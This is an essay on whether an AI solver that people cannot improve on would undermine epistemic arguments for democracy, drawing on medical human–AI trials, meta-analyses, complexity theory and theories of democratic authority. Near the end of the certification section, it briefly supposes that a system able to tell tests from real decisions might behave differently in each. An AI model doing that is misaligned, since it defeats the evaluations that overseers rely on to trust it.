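*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an influential 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases. Half could use a language model in addition to the usual reference materials, and the rest had only those materials. Access to the model barely improved the physicians' scores, although the model working alone scored far higher than they did.

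Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the physicians hadn't known how to use the model. They built a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's, and commented on where the two disagreed. They tested it with 70 clinicians, some of whom saw the AI's assessment first, while others had to answer before seeing it.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

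| Trial | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The percentages in the first two rows measure the quality of reasoning, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the third. The AI has the highest score in every trial. In Everett and colleagues' trial, its lead over the teams is not statistically significant, and its score, given as 90 percent in the abstract and 87 percent in the results section, is based on only 30 responses. The special design may therefore have helped the teams match the AI, but they did not outscore it.

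In the kidney trial, the teams lost accuracy because participants often didn't adopt correct suggestions from the AI. In 178 responses, the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. The Hong–Page model assumes that everybody recognizes a better solution when somebody proposes it, but these trained specialists failed to do so about half the time. They were much better at resisting bad advice, and only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from the AI.

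Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyze each case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. Clinicians who gave their answers first scored about 9 percent lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who let the AI go first. The trial doesn't prove that this influence caused the difference, but the result closely resembles the four-solution example, in which the solver S did worse when a person made a small improvement before it began.

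Diagnosis is an easier test than most policy decisions because it usually has a single right answer. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* comes closer to a policy decision because the 92 physicians in the trial had to choose tests and treatments while weighing their risks. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

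*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on a standard measure. Yet seeing the AI's assessments did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave the AI too little weight. The assessments helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist wasn't.

These tests all used prepared cases, but Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12 percent. They might have learned when to trust the AI or started checking its reports less carefully.

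When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologists and the AI agreed in 54 percent of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. This suggests that many of these diagnoses were mistaken, although treatment can also dissolve a clot in that time. Patient mortality did not change after the AI was introduced. The study did not test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on it overall.

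### The average over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, human–AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is some evidence that people won't improve on a superintelligence.

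In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which writes text or produces images. They had AI agents search for studies and extract the data, which gave them 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But even with these more capable systems, the teams still did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

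That second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, under 9 percent of the total, because most studies never measured the AI alone. It probably also makes the teams look slightly worse than they are. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck in each experiment, and the team is compared with that higher score. This bias is smaller when the AI is much better than the person. The results also varied enormously between experiments. Teams did relatively better when people and AI divided the work, although the analysis can't establish that this was the cause.

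Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind it included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Most participants had a single session with no practice, so they had little chance to find out when to trust the AI.

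When participants had feedback, teams scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the human and the AI working alone. Without feedback, they scored 0.17 below. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with teams 0.30 ahead if they had feedback and 0.31 behind if they didn't. Explanations may simply make an AI more persuasive when people can't check whether it is right.

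Only the last of these four results is clearly different from zero, and no experiment randomly assigned which participants received feedback. But the idea is plausible, and it would explain why specialists who see an AI's suggestions for the first time ignore half of the good ones. The idea is less encouraging for politics, because feedback there is often late or ambiguous, and Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly under those conditions.

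### Whether other AI systems could supply the diversity

Other AI systems might help a strong AI more cheaply than people could, provided that they make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

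Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly due to the questions, because models that have mastered the easy ones will mostly be wrong together on those with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Still, the trend makes it harder to use one leading model to correct another.

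The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out those where one was right and could have corrected the other. In Zöller and colleagues' medical cases, the five models together were more likely than any single one to list the right diagnosis in the top five, but they only matched the best model in ranking it first. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, particularly when the models were wrong, so physicians added a kind of variety that the other models did not.

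Whether a mixed team of AI systems beats a uniform one also depends on how its members' answers are turned into a final answer. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) ran teams of language models on 42 tasks and compared each team's final answer with that of a single strong model. A win rate of 0.5 would mean that the two did equally well.

| Team | How the team arrived at its answer | Win rate |
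|---|---|---|
| Mixed | AI judges chose the best answer | 0.810 |
| Uniform | AI judges chose the best answer | 0.512 |
| Mixed | Majority vote | 0.496 |
| Mixed | A model blended all the answers into one | 0.179 |

The mixed team was therefore excellent or terrible depending on the last step. Blending did badly because it mixes the best answer with all the others. This may also explain why Li and colleagues' mixed team lost to a uniform one, since they blended the answers too.

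Maryanskyy and colleagues derive a threshold for when a mixed team wins. Let M be the average quality of the mixed team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer on each task, and μ the average quality of the uniform team's answers. Let s measure the skill of whoever selects the answer, where 0 is no better than picking at random and 1 means always picking the best. If the expected quality rises in a straight line from M to O as s increases, the mixed team wins when

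s > (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose μ is 0.75, M is 0.6 and O is 0.9. The threshold is then 0.5, so the mixed team wins only if its selector achieves more than half of the possible improvement over a random pick. If the uniform team's quality, μ, rises to 0.87 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 0.9. Once μ reaches O, even a perfect selector can't make the mixed team win. As the best model improves, the mixed team therefore needs a better selector unless its own best answers also improve.

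Maryanskyy and colleagues write that Hong and Page require an effective way to combine answers but don't say what makes it effective. This is a little unfair, because Hong and Page's model in effect assumes that s is 1.

The win rate of 0.810 is probably too high, because the judging process that selected the answers also influenced the scores. When independent judges scored the answers, the win rates fell by 53 to 67 percent, though the methods stayed in roughly the same order. Kim, Garg and colleagues give another reason for caution about AI judges, which is that a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as right. Shared errors therefore make it harder both to produce good answers and to recognize them.

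Developers might be able to create the missing diversity on purpose. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained small language models that had almost no knowledge of a particular topic, such as vaccination or dental hygiene, but were otherwise normal. They asked these models for ideas about that topic and had a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, develop the ideas. These ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those from similar models with ordinary training.

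Gemini tended to replace the unusual ideas with conventional ones, so the researchers had to instruct it to stick to what it was given. The experiment illustrates how a weaker partner can help a stronger one by changing its starting point. It also suggests that new ideas don't have to come from people. However, it covered only four topics and did not test whether the ideas worked.

### How much is left to repair

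The best AI systems are nearly perfect on some problems but not on others. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. AI systems have therefore solved every problem in the tier at least once, so another system or another attempt could in principle correct whatever GPT-6 Astra still gets wrong. People can now improve results on this test only by helping to choose the right answer.

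King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85 percent of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In a later Microsoft AI study, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), both the system and generalist physicians could ask questions and order tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the same journal, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

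On the very hard cases, the system missed 17 percent. If physicians could solve 36 percent of those too, they would raise the total by about six points, to 89 percent, as long as somebody always knew when to listen to them. They might do worse, because the cases the system misses may also be the hardest for people. And if they overrode more than about 7 percent of its correct answers, the gain would disappear. The specialists in the kidney trial failed to adopt a much larger share of correct suggestions.

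### From medical cases to political decisions

These results can show that a weaker party sometimes knows what a stronger one has missed, and how easily a team wastes that knowledge. Both findings are relevant to politics, but the experiments depend on answer keys, which political problems often lack. So an advantage on diagnostic cases, for the AI or for the team, doesn't automatically carry over to a decision about housing or war.

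The medical tests probably underestimate what people can add, because the physicians and the AI read the same case description and neither could contribute a fact about the case that the other lacked. Citizens sometimes know relevant facts that an AI doesn't, as the city technician did in New Haven.

In other respects, the test conditions favored people. The participants were mostly trained professionals who wanted the right diagnosis and had no reason to prefer one disease to another, whereas citizens and politicians often want a particular answer to be true. If kidney specialists reject half of the suggestions that would correct their mistakes, an assembly divided by party might reject even more.

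The results also depend on how people take part. Physicians improved every model when they answered independently and a formula combined the lists of diagnoses, but not when they made the final decision. An assembly could copy the first arrangement by having its members write down their proposals before they see the AI's, but it would then need a way to weight the proposals. Zöller and colleagues could calculate the weights because they knew the correct diagnosis in every case.

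## Whether political problems allow a near-perfect solver

AI systems could become nearly perfect at FrontierMath because its questions are fixed and a computer can check the answers. Political problems often lack both features. A defender of the diversity argument can therefore accept the mathematics of near-perfect solvers but argue that no solver will ever be nearly perfect at politics.

### Problems that nobody can foresee

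Landemore's own reply starts from uncertainty about the future. Her case against a fixed elite runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee which problems a government will have to solve.
2. Every expert is good at some problems and bad at others.
3. So nobody can pick a small group today that is sure to remain the best.
4. A group that includes everyone will probably include whoever the next problem requires.

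Landemore finds a similar idea in what the sophist Protagoras told Socrates about the Athenian assembly. The Athenians listened only to carpenters and engineers when discussing a public building or a warship, and shamed everyone else into silence, but they invited everybody to speak about the public good. She takes this to mean that on some questions the only experts anyone can identify in advance are the group as a whole.

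Suppose a panel of doctors scores 0.9 on epidemics but 0.5 on every other problem, and an assembly of citizens scores 0.8 on everything. The doctors do better on average only if epidemics make up more than 75 percent of the problems. Since nobody knows that they will, the assembly is a sensible choice. But a general solver that scores 0.95 on everything beats the assembly whichever problems come up. The first premise is still true, but it no longer supports choosing the assembly, because the argument also needs the second.

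The second premise doesn't fit a superintelligence well. Landemore could adopt the weaker premise that every solver will eventually meet a problem it handles badly. That is plausible, but she would also have to show that citizens would handle the same problem better, and a problem unlike anything in a system's training may be just as new to the citizens.

Romaniega argues that uncertainty can even count against including everyone. If nobody knows what problems are coming, it seems prudent to choose people competent enough to handle them. He turns Landemore's "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem" into a mock "Enlightened Numbers Trump Numbers" theorem, which admits only people above some level of ability. He doesn't endorse it, since he thinks the whole framework teaches us little, but he is right that her premises don't exclude it. Landemore herself assumes in one passage that citizens on average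 meet a minimal threshold of competence. A superintelligence would presumably pass any threshold that citizens could.

Benson (2021) also concludes in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation is better than every non-democratic alternative.

Uncertainty can also mean plain chance. Suppose the evidence gives one vaccine a 70 percent chance of being better than another. A solver that always chooses the likelier option in such cases will be wrong 30 percent of the time. If the global optimum x* is whatever turns out best, the solver is far from perfect and the difficulty assumption holds. But nobody with the same evidence could do better, so citizens couldn't correct it. If x* is the best choice given the evidence, the solver is perfect. Either way, chance doesn't help the assembly unless some citizens have evidence that the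 solver lacks.

### No free lunch

A defender could look for more general support in the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved, roughly, that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, provided that each method checks the same number of different solutions and learns about the problem only by checking them.

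For example, suppose there are three policies, A, B and C, and each either works or doesn't, which makes eight possible problems. A solver that can test only two policies and chooses A and B finds a working policy in six of the eight problems, missing only the two in which both fail. It would also succeed in six if it tested A and C, or if it used the result of the first test to choose the second. No method does better, because testing one policy reveals nothing about the others.

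If every way of assigning scores to solutions were equally likely, no solver could be near-perfect at everything unless it checked nearly every solution. For example, if a problem has a million solutions, all with different scores, a solver that checks 1,000 of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the best. The difficulty assumption would therefore hold.

A group of citizens working in relay is also a search method, which is a problem for the defender. Averaged over all possible problems, the group does no better than a single solver that checks the same number of solutions, even at random. The group's diversity therefore gives it no advantage, and a faster solver does better because it can check more solutions. If the group checks 500 of the million solutions and a fast computer checks 900,000, the group finds the best one 0.05 percent of the time and the computer 90 percent.

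Averaging over all possible problems is also odd, because most of them look like Hong and Page's random circle, where a solution's value can't be predicted from its neighbors. Real policies usually resemble their neighbors. A sales tax of 20 percent has much the same effects as one of 21 percent. Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that, for a set of equally likely problems, all methods do equally well on average only if the set contains every reshuffling of each problem in it. If the set includes a problem in which rents fall steadily as a city builds more homes, then for all methods to tie, it must also include every problem with the same rents scattered over the different numbers of homes. A solver that expects rents to fall steadily would do badly on the scattered versions, but no city faces them.

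A more modest worry remains, which is that a pattern that held in the past may stop holding. A solver that relies on it would then make mistakes with great confidence. Any system that learns from historical data faces this danger, but so do citizens and experts, who also learned their habits from the past. An assembly has an advantage only if some of its members notice the change before the solver does.

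### Problems too hard to compute

Another reply is that some political problems may be too hard for any feasible computation to solve. If so, the difficulty assumption holds no matter how intelligent the solver becomes.

Suppose a bill contains many yes-or-no provisions, and each of many interest groups will support it if the group gets its way on at least one of the three provisions it cares about. Finding a version that every group supports is an instance of the 3-SAT problem. With 60 provisions, the bill has 2⁶⁰ possible versions, more than a billion billion. Checking whether a version satisfies every group is easy, but finding one that does may be hard.

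The P versus NP problem is whether this gap between finding and checking is real. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all the others. The Hong–Page model contains a similar gap, since its agents recognize a better solution even when they couldn't have found it. If P equaled NP and the fast methods were practical, a solver could quickly find any solution that is quick to check.

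As of November 28, 2026, whether P equals NP was still an open question, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026). Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP. AI systems have recently settled several related questions. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables (here, provisions). *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this doesn't show that P equals NP. The refutation also has no practical use yet. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

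On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that use only additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But algebraic computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proofs don't carry over to P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

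Such judgments go out of date quickly at the moment. On the day Fortnow wrote this, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower limit above 2 on this exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

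Even a proof that P ≠ NP would help the defender less than it seems to, because it would show only that no fast method solves every case of 3-SAT, and governments don't face every case. Existing programs solve 3-SAT problems with 60 variables in well under a second, and they solve some with millions of variables.

A solver can also miss the best solution by very little. For the shortest route between many places on a map, computer scientists have fast methods that are guaranteed to come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. The difficulty assumption would still hold for a solver that used them, however small the chosen percentage. Other problems may not have such methods. If one decided every provision of the bill by tossing a coin, seven in eight of the groups would be satisfied on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than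 this in every case where it is possible to satisfy everyone. A solver could therefore be far from near-perfect on the worst bills, falling short by up to one-eighth.

But citizens couldn't necessarily make up the difference. If the solver searches by trying every version of the bill, 500 citizens who each work as fast as it does would make the search about 500 times faster. Each additional provision doubles the number of versions, so nine more provisions would cancel that gain. Adding 28 provisions would cancel the gain from an electorate of 250 million.

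Human brains don't seem to be exempt from computational limits. If no feasible computation can solve a problem, the assembly probably can't either, and the diversity assumption fails. Citizens might still help if they knew something that made the problem easier, such as which provisions a group would quietly give up. But the defender would need evidence that citizens know such things, and the theory of computation doesn't provide it.

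### Whose value function?

The replies so far assume, as the model does, that everyone shares one value function V. Romaniega points out that this assumption suits technical problems better than democratic politics. The philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people in a free society will disagree about what makes a good life, and Gerald Gaus added that they will disagree about justice too. Romaniega translates both views into the model as violations of the shared V. In Rawls's view, people may have different value functions, but those who are reasonable still agree on which solution is best, whereas in Gaus's view they don't agree even on that.

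Suppose a city has to decide what to put on an empty site. The table shows how three equal-sized groups of citizens value the options.

| Option | Renters | Homeowners | Conservationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment towers | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Detached houses | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Park | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

A solver that always chooses the towers is perfect by the renters' standard and as bad as possible by the homeowners'. How close it comes to perfection is undefined until somebody chooses the value function V.

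A majority vote doesn't settle the matter, because every option loses to another by two groups to one. Renters and conservationists prefer towers to houses, renters and homeowners prefer houses to a park, and homeowners and conservationists prefer a park to towers. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

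One can avoid Arrow's result by also considering how much people care. For instance, the city could weight each group's scores and add them up. If renters get 40 percent of the weight and the other two groups get 30 percent each, the towers come first with 0.55. If homeowners get the 40 percent instead, the houses come first. So whoever sets the weights decides what gets built, and finding the best option after that is the easier task.

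Deep disagreement is a serious objection to calling any system near-perfect at politics, but it is an equally serious objection to applying the theorem there. Suppose the three groups work in relay on the same site. If a change requires everyone's consent, they never leave the option they start with, because every change makes some group worse off. If each group may instead switch to its own favorite, they cycle forever, much like the agents in Thompson's counterexample. So a defender who rejects the solver because of deep disagreement can't then use the theorem to support the assembly.

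Landemore needs her argument to work only where people agree. She lists several results by which one could judge any regime, including peace, economic development and low infant mortality. Almost everyone wants fewer infants to die, so V is close to a shared function on that issue. But then a solver can also be near-perfect at reducing infant mortality, so the challenge still applies in the very area where the theorem might.

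Barrett's baton-passing could still work without a shared V. Suppose somebody proposes towers with a public garden, and all three groups prefer these to plain towers. The groups can adopt the change without settling their dispute, and someone else may then think of another. Barrett suggests this can also explain how policies improve gradually. However, an AI could look for such changes too, and it would be near-perfect in a limited sense if it rarely missed one. This standard doesn't help anyone choose between the towers, the houses and the park, because no switch among them suits everybody.

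### Values people would have if they knew more

An AI might try to supply the missing V. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. If these idealized wishes agreed, they could serve as a common value function, and "near-perfect" would have a clear meaning again.

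Some disagreements would probably disappear in this way. A homeowner who opposes towers because he expects them to increase crime might change his mind if he learned that they don't. But another might understand the housing shortage perfectly well and still prefer houses to towers. In the passage that Romaniega quotes, Gaus considers idealized citizens who reason well from their own standards, and he sees no reason to think they would all arrive at the same proposal.

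Yudkowsky anticipated some of this and wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. That precaution is sensible, but it leaves V undefined in the disputes where people most need a decision. Choosing how to idealize people also requires value judgments. For instance, somebody has to decide whether an idealized person keeps her religion, and different answers could produce a different V.

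Asking real homeowners cannot verify the result either. If they say that the AI has misjudged what they want, it can answer that they would agree if they knew more. That answer might be right, but an AI that had got their values wrong could give it too.

### Recognizing a better answer

Even people who share a value function may be unable to tell which of two policies scores higher on it, although the model assumes that they can. A defender could argue that if people can't judge the solver's answers, they can't know that it is near-perfect and have no good reason to defer to it.

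Suppose a solver always proposes the best policy, which scores 1, while an assembly's own plans score 0.7. If the assembly recognizes half of the improvements and otherwise keeps its own plan, it averages 0.85. The specialists in the kidney trial adopted about half of the correct suggestions. If the assembly adopts every proposal without judging it, its average rises to 1, but it would also adopt any mistakes the solver made. The assembly would have the same difficulty judging proposals from citizens, so the failure of this assumption makes it harder to show that a solver is better but doesn't support the theorem.

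Mathematicians have partly escaped this problem. Anthropic released its proof that VP ≠ VNP in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify step by step. People can therefore trust a proof that they couldn't have found and may struggle to follow. As Popular AI notes about the earlier result, they still have to check what the formal statement means. A computer can confirm that the statement has been proved, but not that it is the one people cared about. No program can check a pension reform this way, and the closest equivalent to a formal statement would be the disputed V.

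### How many cases would it take?

Without a way to check each answer, people would have to rely on the solver's record. A solver that fails each independent case with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting n cases in a row right. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is about 3/n.

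| Checked cases with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Showing that a solver succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, as in Page's footnote, therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16 percent. Ruling out a catastrophe rate above one in a million decisions takes three million cases without a catastrophe.

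Medical researchers can assemble thousands of cases with known diagnoses, but a legislature that passes 150 laws a year would need 20 years to produce 3,000. Even then, nobody would know how many of the laws were the best available, because people see only what happened under the law they passed, not what would have happened under the alternatives. If unemployment falls after a tax cut, a different tax cut might have reduced it more.

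The cases also have to be independent, and political decisions rarely are. A solver with a faulty model of inflation could get every budget wrong for a decade. If 3,000 decisions fall into 30 batches that succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as 30 cases, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 9.5 percent. The record is also of little use once conditions change or the developer replaces the system with a new version. And a system that can distinguish tests from real decisions might behave differently in each.

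Certification is more realistic for small, frequent decisions. An agency could have a system process thousands of benefit claims and let independent officials examine a random sample. It could also compare the system's forecasts of rents or hospital admissions with the actual figures. A good record would justify some trust in the system on similar tasks, much as the Athenians trusted their carpenters about buildings, but less trust in its judgment about whether to go to war.

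Nobody has certified democratic assemblies by this standard either. The evidence Landemore cites consists of broad correlations, for example that democracies avoid famines and tend not to fight one another. This evidence favors democracy over other human governments, but it doesn't show how often an assembly finds the best policy, let alone that it would beat a superintelligence.

Uncertainty about the solver therefore doesn't necessarily favor the assembly. Suppose the assembly scores 0.8, and the solver scores 0.998, or 0.5 if it has a hidden flaw. The solver is the better choice on average as long as the chance of a flaw is below about 40 percent. But if the flaw would cause a disaster ten times as bad as the difference between the best and worst ordinary policies, the chance must be below about 2 percent. To be confident that it is that low, people would need good evidence about how the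 solver behaves in situations that have never occurred.

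## What losing the diversity argument would mean for democratic authority

Suppose developers build a solver that people cannot improve on, and everyone accepts this because of its record, though such a record would be hard to compile. The diversity argument would then give no reason to prefer an assembly to the solver. Whether that is a reason to give up democracy depends on what one thinks makes democracy legitimate.

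### Who would have to change their mind

In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, the philosopher Michael Hannon splits epistemic democracy into two claims. The normative thesis is that democratic procedures must have epistemic value to be legitimate. The descriptive thesis is that they do have it, in that they tend to reach correct decisions. One can accept either thesis without the other. Most people who reject the normative thesis are proceduralists, who think democracy is legitimate because of how it treats people, for example by giving everyone an equal say.

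| Position | Normative thesis | Descriptive thesis | Effect of an unbeatable solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic democrat | Accepts | Accepts | Serious if democracy has to decide best, none if it only has to decide well enough |
| Epistocrat | Accepts | Rejects | Replaces the human experts as the preferred ruler |
| Proceduralist who thinks democracy decides well | Rejects | Accepts | Removes a bonus |
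| Proceduralist who thinks democracy decides badly | Rejects | Rejects | None |

The first row needs two answers because the solver refutes neither thesis as Hannon words them. An assembly that scores 0.8 still scores 0.8 after somebody builds a solver that scores 1. The solver refutes only the comparative claim that democracy decides better than every alternative. Hannon isn't careful about this difference. He states both theses without a comparison, but later accepts the philosopher Cristina Lafont's point that epistemic democrats would have to abandon democracy if a benevolent dictator achieved better results. Only those who think the right to govern belongs to whoever decides best would have to do so.

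Losing the diversity argument would damage Landemore's position most, since she claims that democracy probably beats any non-democratic procedure. She has also suggested that epistemic arguments might defeat the case for rule by experts "for good", and the solver would revive that case. But she answers "So what?" to the worry that support for democracy might collapse if epistemic democrats turned out to be wrong, because she thinks theorists shouldn't defend only the propositions that suit their prejudices. Hannon agrees.

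Estlund requires much less of democracy, only that it do better than chance and better than any other procedure that reasonable people could accept. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann think that incompetence would erode a democracy's legitimacy, but an assembly doesn't become incompetent because a solver is competent. All three would have to worry if there were evidence that democracies decide badly, but not merely because something else decides better.

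Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, tries to defend democracy against epistocracy by requiring that good decisions also be impartial, meaning that they don't favor some groups for morally arbitrary reasons. He thinks universal suffrage and accountable rulers reduce this bias. His argument assumes fallible, morally imperfect rulers, and he concedes that it may not defeat every hypothetical rival to democracy. The solver is such a rival if its value function V already counts favoritism as a defect. If a company had biased V toward its own interests, his argument would apply in full.

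The solver doesn't contradict proceduralists, but they would have to accept worse outcomes than the solver's to keep democracy. In the earlier example of an epidemic that could kill ten million people, an assembly that scores 0.8 would allow two million more deaths than a solver that scores 1. Hannon advises defenders of democracy to ask why good outcomes should matter more than liberty, equality and self-determination. That is a good question for Landemore, but proceduralists would have to explain why those values should matter more than good outcomes, and they could no longer answer that no better ruler is available.

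### The town engineer

The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that epistemic democracy faces a problem even without a superintelligence. Hannon quotes her description of the "authority dilemma", which arises whenever somebody is recognized as knowing the correct decision. People can either follow that person, in which case they are not deciding democratically, or insist on a democratic decision that they can't defend on epistemic grounds.

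In her example, a town is considering building a bridge. She stipulates that the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable, and the town engineer, who is competent to judge, concludes that it would. A vote on its stability would be pointless and possibly dangerous.

Hannon answers only one version of this challenge, which asks how anyone could know that democracy decides well without already knowing the correct decisions. He replies that one can test a procedure on cases where the results are uncontroversial and extrapolate. Estlund, for instance, would check whether a form of government avoids famine, genocide and economic collapse. Hannon also cites a logic puzzle that about 15 percent of people solve alone and up to 80 percent solve after discussing it in a group. And sometimes people can agree that a policy made things better without agreeing that it was the best one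 available. If growth is sluggish, for example, a stimulus package and a tax cut might each be better than doing nothing.

This is a decent defense against the charge that epistemic democracy is incoherent, but it doesn't defend democracy against the solver, because anyone can run the same tests on the solver. If the solver avoids more famines than assemblies do, then by Hannon's method it is an identifiable authority, like the town engineer, on every problem of that kind, and Peter's dilemma returns. Peter accepts that democracy has a smaller role where such an authority exists.

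A town can follow the engineer and still be democratic, contrary to what Peter assumes, so the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. A council that hires an engineer, acts on her report and can dismiss her is still governing the town. It also decides matters that her report doesn't cover, such as whether a bridge is worth higher taxes. Most democrats can give this answer, but it does little for Landemore, because the council has the right to decide but adds no insight into bridges.

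### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) gives the best-known account of why the engineer's knowledge doesn't put her in charge. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by issuing commands. The state has legitimacy, in his sense, when it is permitted to issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. Neither follows from expertise. Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know that a patient needs an operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

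Estlund gives a religious example in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). If whoever knows best may rule, then whether Catholics may rule everyone else depends only on whether Catholicism is true. Most people, including many Catholics, would presumably reject that. Estlund concludes that a claim to expertise can justify power only if the claim is acceptable from a wide range of reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. He excludes crazy or vicious views and admits that drawing the boundary takes work.

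Decision quality still matters in Estlund's theory, much as it does in a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong. But if juries decided by tossing coins, it is hard to see why he should respect their verdicts. A verdict binds him, even when it is wrong, because the procedure tends to get things right. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way, and he doesn't deny that some more knowledgeable group might be more accurate.

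The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference seems at first to contradict this. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he proposed that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. The current entry *Principle of epistemic deference* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, says humanity should defer "to it", which could mean obedience. An earlier version says humanity should defer to its "opinion", which concerns only what to believe.

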